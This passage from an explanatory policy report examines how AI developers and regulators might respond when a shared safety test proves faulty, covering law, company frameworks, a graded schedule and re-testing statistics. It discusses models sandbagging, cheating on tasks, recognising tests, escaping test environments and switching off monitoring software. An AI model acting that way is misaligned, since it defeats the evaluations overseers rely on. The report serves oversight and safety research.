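| A model contributes to serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days for a first report |
| A model contributes to a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A model contributes to a death | 10 days |
| A model contributes to serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
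| An independent evaluator wants to publish a finding | The developer can delay it by at most 30 business days, except in exceptional cases |
| New evidence undermines the case for a release | "A reasonable amount of time" |
| An approved reference model loses that status | 6 months |

The rule in the last row could let one faulty test affect several models. A developer can skip some safety work for a new model by showing that it is no riskier than an older one. If the older model loses its status as a reference, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped. Six months is a long time if the same faulty test made both models look safe.

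### Who has to follow it, and who checks

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek aren't on the list.

The AI Act still applies to companies that haven't signed the Code of Practice. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that signing brings a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume a company that follows the Code is complying with the Act. Other companies have to prove compliance another way, and Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, notes that they can expect more requests for information. Developers have longer, until August 2027, to bring models released before August 2025 into line, according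 to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the office prefers to start with technical discussions and uses its formal powers when the discussions are not enough.

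The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. More than ten weeks after the disclosures, the AI Office was still collecting information, so it is unlikely to be the first to act on a faulty test.

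Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts testing outside the regulator's authority. Their argument concerns accidents during tests, and it would be harder to apply to the Model Report for a model already on sale, because the report is part of the developer's case for selling it.

The Commission's strongest power, to restrict, withdraw or recall models, seems to be for emergencies. A spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could use it "in extreme cases", as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. A benchmark with a few broken tasks would hardly be an extreme case.

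Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, points out that the AI Office enforces rules whose key terms developers partly define. Developers take positions on what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. B would likewise be the first to judge whether A's finding has "materially" undermined its claim. Martino Lena proposes publicly classifying such choices so that outsiders can see them even where the law leaves developers free to choose.

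The AI Office already has some ways to check B's judgement. A Model Report must include at least five random samples of a model's work from each relevant evaluation, and the office can ask for more. Five are too few to find most faults. If a problem affects 10% of runs, five samples have only a 41% chance of including a case, while 50 samples have a chance of over 99%. The office can also send A's finding to every signatory, and the Code requires signatories to consider relevant information from the office when they identify risks.

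The public gets less information, because companies need only publish summaries of their Model Reports, and only in some circumstances. B could revise its claim for the AI Office and leave the old score in its public system card.

### American law

California and New York regulate what developers publish. Neither clearly requires them to revise a risk assessment when somebody finds a fault in it.

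The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies its fullest requirements to companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and explain the change. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new or substantially modified model. Finding a flaw in a test doesn't modify the model, so it doesn't require a new summary. Companies also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models, normally every three months, and could include a correction there.

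California also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. B's system card probably met that exception if nobody knew about the fault when B wrote it. B would find it harder to rely on the exception if it repeated the claim after reading A's finding. Courts would have to decide whether leaving the old card online counts as repeating the claim. The ban also gives companies a reason to say less, as a reader objected in a discussion of *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*.

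The law's incident reports won't usually cover a faulty test either. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but most of the listed incidents involve actual harm. One exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, though this doesn't count in an evaluation designed to bring out the behaviour.

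New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. It has the same annual review, 30-day deadline and exception for good-faith statements, but allows 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*). New York's financial regulator can add reporting duties by rule (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026), so it could set a deadline for reporting faulty tests without a new law.

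Congress is considering stronger rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which would help if a finding arrived by then but less if the model was already in use. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies, where they could check test records themselves. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Its July version included independent audits and "ongoing assessments" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Its sponsors have since revised it. A duty to revise old claims would probably fit best in an assessment that continues after release.

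Auditors may arrive before any of these laws. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An auditor who works for several companies could quickly spot a fault they share, but could also repeat the same fault at each company, as shared testers have done.

### What the companies have promised

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to require a new assessment when a model became much more capable or when six months of improvements in elicitation had accumulated. Version 3, from February 2026, dropped the company's unilateral commitment to pause and introduced risk reports every three to six months. An outside finding would ordinarily go into the next report, though Anthropic can act sooner, as it chose to do in July.

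OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework lets staff ask the Safety Advisory Group for an urgent review if the company's understanding of a model's safety changes and it needs to respond quickly. A finding at another lab could qualify, but someone at OpenAI has to decide that it does. The one event at other companies that the framework mentions is a rival releasing a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then loosen its own requirements, on conditions that include announcing the change.

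OpenAI introduced safety cases in November 2026. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release. A finding that arrives during this process could lead OpenAI to hold the model back at either review. After release, a finding seems more likely to go through the fast track.

The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework provides for updates to a safety case after deployment, in response to red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model fail) or a change in the expected threats. If A discovers a new way to use a model in an attack, the finding easily fits these grounds for an update, but a discovery that a benchmark miscounts its results fits them less well. The framework sets no deadline for the update.

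An outside finding can therefore lead to a review at any of the three companies, but doesn't automatically start one. They could change this with a short addition to their policies, such as a promise to decide within five business days whether a published fault affects a current claim. Because California requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, the promise would have legal force there.

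### Deadlines in other industries

Aviation regulators can act within a day. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues an airworthiness directive when it finds an unsafe condition in one aircraft that is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The next day the FAA grounded about 171 similar planes until airlines had inspected them.

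An earlier case shows the danger of a milder response. After a 737 MAX 8 crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, the FAA took nine days to order changes to the flight manual, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. That December, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. In March 2019, a second MAX 8 crashed in Ethiopia, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the fleet three days later.

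If A and B used the same test, the test is like a shared aircraft design, and a fault in one copy is good evidence of a fault in the other. The comparison is weaker for the models, since each company trains its own. Airlines also knew which bolts and fittings to inspect and could check a plane in hours, while B may need weeks to find out whether its model is above a threshold. Each false alarm would therefore keep a model out of use for much longer than a plane.

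Medical regulators have dealt with a problem closer to B's, a test that gave false reassurance. In May 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned that lead tests from Magellan Diagnostics could give falsely low results on blood from a vein. Health officials advised retesting children under six whose result had been below 10 micrograms per decilitre. They didn't wait for proof that a particular child had been misdiagnosed, and they concentrated on the low results, which the fault could have made falsely reassuring.

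Doctors could retest these children with a more reliable method, but AI developers have no such reference test for dangerous abilities. A company can recall a model that runs on its own computers by switching it off, but if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it can't delete everyone's copies. The FDA's principle of grading recalls by severity is still useful. Class I is for products with a reasonable chance of causing serious harm or death, and Class III is for those unlikely to harm anyone.

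Manufacturers have a similar rule for measuring instruments. Under the quality standard ISO 9001, a company that finds an instrument unfit for its purpose must determine whether the instrument's earlier measurements are still valid, and act if necessary. It must do this even if no defective product has turned up.

Software security researchers delay publishing the details of a flaw to protect users, because the details could help attackers before a fix is ready. Project Zero, the Google team that retested Meta's benchmark, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details, or seven days if attackers are already using it. Disclosing that a benchmark has broken tasks gives attackers very little help, so a long delay would mainly protect the developers' reputations. The case for delay is stronger when the details show how to bring out a dangerous ability or evade a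 monitor. The lab that found the flaw can then warn other labs privately and publish the flaw's existence while withholding the method.

### Should B suspend the model at once?

People who favour automatic suspension can argue that B no longer meets the burden of proof, but most suspensions would be false alarms. In the previous section's worked example, A's finding reduced B's confidence that its model was below the threshold from 95.7% to 86.4%. If B suspended every model in that position, about six in seven would be below the threshold.

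Whether that is too many depends on the costs. Let *p* be the chance that the model is above the threshold, *H* the expected harm per day if it is, and *C* the cost per day of suspending it. If suspension would prevent all of the harm, B should suspend when

*p* × *H* > *C*.

Before the finding, *p* was 4.3%, so releasing the model made sense only if *H* was less than about 23 times *C*. After the finding, *p* is 13.6%, so B should suspend the model if *H* is more than about seven times *C*. The finding therefore changes the decision when *H* is between about seven and 23 times *C*. B can keep the model available while it checks if *H* is only three times *C*, but shouldn't have released it if *H* is 100 times *C*.

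Nobody knows *H* and *C* this precisely, but the formula shows why B should consider measures short of full suspension. B could limit the risky uses to customers it has vetted, add monitoring, or turn on the safeguards it had planned for a more dangerous model. If a restriction prevents nearly all of the harm at a tenth of the cost of suspension, it is worth imposing at roughly a tenth of the probability that would justify suspension.

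Full suspension can also harm other people. Hospitals, schools and security teams may depend on the model for work that can't wait. If B takes down a model that defenders use to find software flaws, attackers with another model gain an advantage. But a short interruption is possible. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days in September 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access, although the pause did not take a product away from customers.

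The opposite policy is to wait for evidence that the fault changed B's own result. This avoids many false alarms, and first reports need checking. Google's headline comparison with Meta's test, for example, used a score that a second fault had inflated. But B controls most of the evidence, so this policy would reward B for investigating slowly. Some faults may also never leave visible evidence. If B's monitor can't detect sandbagging, for instance, B could wait indefinitely for it to flag a case.

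Delay also does more harm while a model is new and its use is growing. If B takes seven weeks to check a model that will have a successor in ten, people will have used the model relying on a doubtful claim for most of its time as the leading model.

An automatic rule would also be easy to abuse. A could publish a weak finding about a test that its rivals use and force them to withdraw their products. Regulators can't solve this by ignoring rivals' findings, because rivals are sometimes right, as Google's researchers were about Meta's test. It would be better to judge the finding by what A provides with it. B can check the claim within days if A names the affected tasks, describes its settings and shares some transcripts. If A publishes only a percentage, B has good reason to ask for more detail before restricting anything.

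Honest labs might also keep quiet, because an automatic rule would suspend A's model too if A relied on the same test as B. Aviation has a partial solution, in which the FAA generally doesn't penalise pilots for an unintentional violation if they promptly report it to a confidential safety programme run by NASA. Signatories to the Code similarly recognise that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. Regulators could treat prompt reports of faulty tests the same way, and reserve penalties for developers who hide the faults.

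### A graded schedule

No regulator or developer has adopted the schedule below. It is an inference from the rules and cases above, and people could reasonably argue for different numbers of days.

| What the finding could mean for B | When to act | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| Something may be causing harm now | The same day | Stop the tests or restrict the model, and warn anyone affected |
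| A flaw may hide a dangerous ability or tendency, and the possible error is bigger than the safety margin | Within five business days | Treat the claim as unsupported, tell the regulator and add temporary safeguards |
| A flaw makes the model look safer than it is, but the margin is clearly wide enough | In the next scheduled report | Record the flaw and the calculation |
| A flaw only inflated a capability score, and no safety claim needs that score to be high | Within 30 days | Correct the public record |

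The five days are for deciding and taking precautions, since B can rarely finish new tests in that time. B should then have about 20 business days to test, in line with the Code's suggestion. If B still can't support its claim after those five weeks, it should treat the model as having reached the threshold and keep the stronger safeguards in place until it can. The cost of those safeguards would give B a reason to finish testing.

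B should be stricter if the finding arrives before release. Waiting then takes only some time, whereas withdrawing a model later would disrupt B's customers. If the model's weights will be downloadable, the period before release may be B's only chance to act.

Somebody also has to check how B sorts the finding, because B will be tempted to call every margin wide. B should write down its reasons within the same five days, even if it decides to change nothing, and keep them for the regulator. A short entry could state which test has the fault, how many points the fault could shift the score, and how far the model was from the threshold.

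Contamination usually belongs in the last row. The leaks OpenAI found with its probe gave the three companies reason to correct their scores, but not to withdraw a model. B should act faster if it justified a release by citing its model's skill at defensive work.

For cheating, B can first recalculate its score under each of METR's rules. If the model stays below the threshold under all of them, B only has to correct the record. Otherwise, B has five days to respond. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the five-day deadline would have applied with any time-horizon threshold between 11 and 270 hours. Cheating that takes a model into someone else's computer system calls for action the same day.

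Under-elicitation will often need the five-day response, because it can make a margin look wider than it is. Suppose B's model scored 5% on a cyber test with 2 million tokens, against a threshold of 25%. A larger token budget added 25 points in AISI's illustration, which is more than B's 20-point margin. B could temporarily limit customers' runs to the budget it tested, but a determined attacker could split the work into smaller jobs, so B would need other safeguards too. If the threshold were 80%, B could reasonably leave the matter for its next report.

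Sandbagging is an exception to the rule about margins. A wide margin offers little reassurance when a model can choose a score far below the threshold. If B finds signs of sandbagging in its own model, it should use the five-day response for every inability argument about that model. Sandbagging at A is much weaker evidence about B's model and can normally wait for B's next report. But if A discovers that a certain kind of monitor misses sandbagging, and B's claim depends on a clean result from a similar monitor, B has five days to respond.

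If the flaw is evaluation awareness, the urgency depends on the claim. If B claims only that its model misbehaves less often than the previous one, and the difference is large, it can report a corrected figure in the next scheduled update. B can't wait that long if it claims that severe misbehaviour happens in fewer than one in 10,000 runs. Within five days, it can require a person's approval for more of the model's actions, such as deleting files or changing the software that monitors it. This reduces the possible harm even if B never finds out how often its model recognised the test.

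## What re-testing would let a safety case absorb the finding?

Temporary safeguards give B a few weeks. B has to use that time to find out whether its claim still holds, and then rewrite the safety case accordingly.

AI developers usually write a system card for a release and move on to the next model. Buhl and colleagues explain that engineers in other industries keep a safety case up to date for as long as the system is in use. If a safety case assumes that a model refuses a certain share of harmful requests, for example, the developer should measure the actual share after release. It should also decide in advance which events require an update, such as a new *jailbreak* (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards). *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) also call for developers to keep revising their safety cases.

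*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan and colleagues, 2024) proposed software that would do part of this work, using two methods from self-driving cars. In the first, the developer writes the argument in a form a computer can check, so that when the system changes, the software flags the claims that depend on the changed part. In the second, the developer sets *safety performance indicators*, which are measurements with set limits, each attached to a particular claim. For B's cyber claim, one indicator could be the best score any lab has published on the same test. The software could then alert B the day A published a higher one. It couldn't detect a kind of fault that nobody had thought to measure, so someone at B would still have to read other labs' research. Barrett and colleagues (2025) left it to future work to determine how such indicators should change a developer's confidence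 in a claim.

### Records to keep before anything goes wrong

B can re-test a model only if it still has it, and can search only the transcripts it kept.

| What to keep | What B needs it for |
|---|---|
| Each released model version, with its instructions and safeguard settings, plus a version that doesn't refuse | Testing the model that people are using, not its successor |
| Full transcripts, with reasoning, tool output, token counts and the reason each run stopped | Counting the results that the fault affected |
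| Numbered versions of the scaffold, tasks, grader and software environment | Repeating the old result before changing anything |
| A register that links each safety claim to its tests and methods | Finding every claim the fault could affect |

Storing a model is cheap. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model is about two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. But a thief could steal an archived copy as easily as a current one, so B has to guard both. B should also keep some unfinished versions. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of the final version could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

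The register is probably the hardest of these to produce, because B first has to state exactly what it is claiming. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. OpenAI has moved some way towards making such claims. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and treats full safety cases as a longer-term aim.

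B should keep its register and transcripts where its own models can't alter them. Barrett and colleagues warn in their RobotCorp study that an attack on the records and tools behind a safety case can itself lead to harm.

### The first five days

With those records in place, B can work through seven steps:

1. Receive the finding and ask for the details.
2. Look up every claim that depends on the affected test or method.
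3. Mark the doubtful claims as provisional and add safeguards.
4. Search the stored transcripts.
5. Run the corrected test on the same model version.
6. Have an outsider check the result.
7. Publish the revised claim with the reasons for the change.

In an invented case, B has a large model and a small one in public use, and its register has three entries. All three results come from B's basic scaffold with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, and each test has 100 tasks, each run five times.

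| Claim | Score | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The large model can't carry out a serious cyberattack | 24% on a cyber test | 50% |
| The small model can't carry out a serious cyberattack | 12% on the same cyber test | 50% |
| The large model can't switch off the software that monitors it | 8% on a sabotage test | 20% |

Lab A then announces that a better scaffold has raised its own model's score on the cyber test from 30% to 58%. The new scaffold has a debugger, makes the model plan before it acts, and allows 50 million tokens.

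B first has to decide whether to believe A's finding, since the extra points could come from cheating. It asks A for the scaffold, the settings and 60 randomly chosen transcripts of successful runs. B's reviewers find no cheating in them. By the rule of three (3 divided by the number of transcripts), cheating probably explains less than 5% of A's successes, or under about three of its 58 points, so B takes the finding seriously.

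Next, B searches the register. A search for the cyber test's name would find the first two claims but miss the third, which rests on the sabotage test. That test used the same weak scaffold and low token cap, so it may understate ability in the same way. The register therefore has to list methods as well as tests.

B then estimates how large the error could be. Adding A's 28-point gain to the large model's cyber score gives 52%, and multiplying the model's odds of success by the same factor as A's rose gives about 50%, so both estimates reach the threshold. For the sabotage test, the two methods give 36% and 22%, against a threshold of 20%. B therefore marks both claims about the large model as provisional. The small model's cyber score rises only to 40% or 31%, so B records the calculation, leaves that claim in force and plans to re-test it with the others.

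Within five business days, B tells its regulator and adds safeguards for the large model. It limits help with attack code to customers it has vetted, and watches for accounts that split an attack into many small requests. It also requires a person's approval before the model changes any monitoring software.

### What can the old transcripts settle?

B has 500 transcripts of the large model's cyber test, and 120 are successes. Each transcript records why the run stopped, so a simple program can sort many of the 380 failures. It finds 150 in which the model ran out of tokens and 35 in which the model tried to use a tool that the scaffold lacked. Reviewers find ten more in which the grader rejected correct work.

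If all 195 of those runs had succeeded, the score would have been 63%, so the old records can't show that the claim still holds. With only 50 such runs, the score could have risen to 34% at most, and these faults alone would not have threatened the claim. B would still have needed a new test, because a better scaffold can also help with runs that failed for less obvious reasons.

Other faults, such as cheating or an attempt to leave the test environment, take judgement to spot. A developer that can't review every record has to decide how many to sample. If a fault occurs independently in a fraction *p* of records, the chance of finding none in *n* records is

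(1 − *p*)^*n*.

For small *p*, this falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95% rule used earlier for AISI's records. As before, dividing by *d*, the fraction of faults the reviewer catches, allows for missed faults.

| Rate to rule out | Clean records needed if the reviewer catches every fault | If it catches 80% | If it catches half |
|---|---|---|---|
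| 1 in 20 | 60 | 75 | 120 |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 375 | 600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,750 | 6,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 37,500 | 60,000 |

B's 500 transcripts could therefore rule out a fault rate above about 0.6%. That limits the error in a test score to about half a point, but it is far too loose a bound to support a claim that some misbehaviour happens in fewer than one run in 10,000.

To estimate *d*, B can hide known examples among the records and see how many the reviewer finds. If the reviewer finds 45 out of 50, the best estimate is 90%, but the true figure could easily be as low as 80%, so B should plan for 80%. The planted examples must be as hard to spot as real ones.

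If the search turns up one fault, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7. With one fault in 30,000 records, the true rate could be as high as 1.6 in 10,000. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000, B would then need about 47,000 records in total, with no other faults.

All this assumes that the sample is random and the records are independent. Thirty thousand runs of one scenario are weak evidence about another, and Anthropic's first scan showed that a very large search can leave out the runs that matter. B should also take extra records from its longest runs and have the reviewer read each one to the end, because incidents like Irregular's tend to happen late in a run.

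In practice, an AI reviewer reads everything and people check its work. Suppose it flags 800 out of 40,000 transcripts, and people read all of those plus 600 of the other 39,200. Even if they find no faults among the 600, 0.5% of the unflagged transcripts, or 196, could still be faulty. A human spot check can therefore expose a bad AI reviewer without confirming that a rare fault is absent.

### Running the test again

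B has to test the exact version that it released. If it uses a newer model because that one is easier to run, it won't know whether a higher score comes from the scaffold or the model. It should start by repeating the original test, since a change in the software environment could also move the score. B's results for the large model on the cyber test are as follows:

| Set-up | Score |
|---|---|
| Original result | 24% |
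| Original set-up, repeated | 25% |
| A's scaffold, 50 million tokens | 37% |
| A's scaffold after two weeks of adaptation, 50 million tokens | 43% |
| The adapted scaffold, 100 million tokens | 44% |
| The adapted scaffold, with further training of the model | 47% |

The repeat is close to the original, so the environment seems sound. Adapting the scaffold matters because A designed it around its own model, which may use a different command format from B's. B adapts it on a few spare tasks from the same test, because using the 100 scored tasks might fit the scaffold to their answers.

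B can get the results for both the 50-million-token and 100-million-token caps from a single set of runs by noting when each run succeeded, as long as it doesn't tell the model the cap. Doubling the cap added only one point, which suggests B has given the model nearly all the tokens it can use. For the last row, B took the version that doesn't refuse and trained it on correct solutions to the spare tasks. This guards against refusals and most known forms of sandbagging.

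B then gives an outside evaluator the model, the scaffold and the transcripts. Buhl and colleagues suggest that reviewers reproduce selected evaluations. This would reveal arithmetic mistakes or invented results, but a tester who repeats B's method exactly will probably repeat its weaknesses, so the evaluator also needs time to try to beat B's score. It tries its own scaffold and reaches 49%.

That is still one point below the threshold, and B might be tempted to restore its claim. But the 100 tasks are only a sample of the attacks that matter. Runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so B cautiously counts each task as one observation. The standard error is then

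√(0.49 × 0.51 / 100) = 0.05,

or five points. The upper 95% limit is 1.645 standard errors above the score, at 57%. B repeats the process for its other two claims:

| Claim | Old score | Best new score | Upper limit | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, cyberattack | 24% | 49% | 57% | 50% | Withdraw the claim |
| Small model, cyberattack | 12% | 21% | 28% | 50% | Keep the claim, with a narrower margin |
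| Large model, monitoring | 8% | 15% | 21% | 20% | Leave it provisional and test on more tasks |

For the last claim, a larger test may be enough. If the score stayed at 15% on 300 tasks, the upper limit would fall to about 18%.

### What does the revised claim look like?

B no longer claims that its large model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack. It treats the model as having reached the threshold and argues instead that its safeguards keep the risk acceptable. This new argument needs its own evidence, such as tests of how often people get past the safeguards. The temporary restrictions stay in place until B has that evidence.

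B now states the conditions for its conclusion about the small model. With the best scaffold that B and the evaluator could find, and up to 100 million tokens, the model scores 21%, with an upper limit of 28%. The claim expires after six months, or sooner if a new scaffold adds more than 15 points. A 15-point gain would raise the upper limit to 43%, still below the threshold. The RobotCorp study similarly limits its claim to a set period and examines whether the agent's abilities could grow too much before that period ends.

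B should publish the old and new scores together and explain the difference. METR did something similar in May 2026, when it published the original and updated versions of its review of an Anthropic risk report, with an appendix on the differences (METR, 2026). It expected Anthropic to change the public report to match, and promised a further review if those changes affected its opinion. If B replaced the old system card, readers would not learn that B's first test had missed half of the model's measured ability, which they need to know to judge how large B's next safety margin should be.

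The result should also change B's company-wide policy. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) proposes feedback in both directions between a developer's safety policy and its safety cases. Here, B would raise its standard token cap and replace the basic scaffold before testing its next model, to avoid repeating the error.

### How would B hear about the fault?

In the worked case, A published its finding. If A had told nobody, B's claim would have stayed in place.

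Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, agreed in March 2025 to share information privately about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. A scaffold that reveals unexpected hacking ability fits that description, but a grader that miscounts results fits it less well. The public and developers outside the forum may not learn what members share.

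Labs can also test each other's models. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's public models. Anthropic's reason, quoted in VentureBeat, was that there are too many ways to design such tests for one team to explore them all. A cross-test can show a developer that its own tests missed something, but a flaw in the visiting lab's test would also affect the other lab's result. To check an inability argument, each lab could run its best scaffold on the other's model.

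Government institutes and independent evaluators are well placed to spot shared faults because they work with several developers. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR had access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during the same month. An evaluator with that access can ask all four companies the same question at once. But if it finds a fault at one, its confidentiality agreement may prevent it from naming the company or giving details to the other three.

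A supplier can contact all its customers directly, as Irregular did in July. Irregular waited to publish its own account until all the relevant customers had commented publicly, out of respect for their processes. Its customers therefore got an early warning, but a lab that had built a similar environment itself had to rely on what those customers chose to publish.

Project Zero's private warnings and delayed publication are part of *coordinated disclosure*, a more general system in software security. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposed extending this system to AI models, to cover any behaviour outside a model's intended purpose. In 2025 a group led by Shayne Longpre called for standard flaw reports, legal protection for good-faith testers and a central way to pass reports to every affected developer.

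In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting flaws and found that they don't work well together. One system's form has seven fields and another's has 53. Eight of the 12 coordinate between organisations to some extent, but recipients don't share reports by default, so someone who finds a flaw in five companies' models may have to report it five times. FLARE-AI is an open-source form that can send one report to many developers and databases. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the 49 experts who advised on it.

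FLARE-AI's categories describe flaws in AI systems, but A's finding is about a test. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know which model and version a report concerns, and how the person reporting had access to it. A report about a faulty test would instead need to specify the benchmark version, the affected tasks, the scaffold and the settings.

It would also have to reach every lab that used the test. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes disclosure centres where organisations subscribe to tags, so that Meta, for instance, gets every report tagged with its model Llama 3.3. The same system could have a tag for each benchmark. If B's register listed the tests behind its claims, B would know which tags to follow.

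Companies that buy AI models would need warnings too. To look up which of its claims A's finding affects, RobotCorp would need its supplier to share the model's safety case, and Barrett and colleagues note that AI developers don't currently make safety cases available.

### Evaluators inside the labs

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside the companies. These evaluators can check an old claim against internal records, though they can't always publish what they find.

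Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six staff have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes but can require some redactions.

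This was a considerable change. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report to work from for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October under earlier terms. Anthropic could have stopped publication, but it required no redactions.

METR published its first reports using the deeper access on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider had publicly questioned the kind of claim B makes about its own models.

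But readers can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed which kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A committee of British MPs asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, declined to give the committee the full report because the information could help other AI developers. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

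OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI could detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests may have missed | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
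| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, starting in early December |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The Transluce pilot comes closest to the re-testing that B needs. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce staff will see safety case documents and many transcripts from past training and evaluation runs. OpenAI decides whether to give them more access, and Transluce will report what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. OpenAI can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so if it finds a faulty test while studying one of those, other labs may not learn of it. The full findings go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

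*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a different restriction on Apollo, which can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a test had been miscounting results, Apollo would have to find the fault in the records itself or wait for OpenAI to confirm it. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls this right to explain the limits of Apollo's work an essential part of the agreement.

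Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but argues they fall short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators employee-level access. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. The first assessments also focus on alignment and safeguards, so a developer whose capability test proved faulty would need a separate agreement to get the result checked.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or refute specific safety claims by the developer. That would fit well with a register, because the evaluator could pick one entry and ask for everything that supports it.

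### What stands in the way?

Computing is a fairly small part of the cost of a cyber re-test. B's case involved about 3,500 runs, including the outsider's. AISI paid about $10 per run with a cap of 50 million tokens. If doubling the cap to 100 million doubles the price, B's runs would cost about $70,000. The weeks of skilled work on the scaffold would probably cost more, and tests that need a biology laboratory can be far more expensive. B can save money by doing the cheapest checks first, as it did when it sorted the old failures by cause. Labs that use the same test can also pay its supplier to repair it once for all of them.

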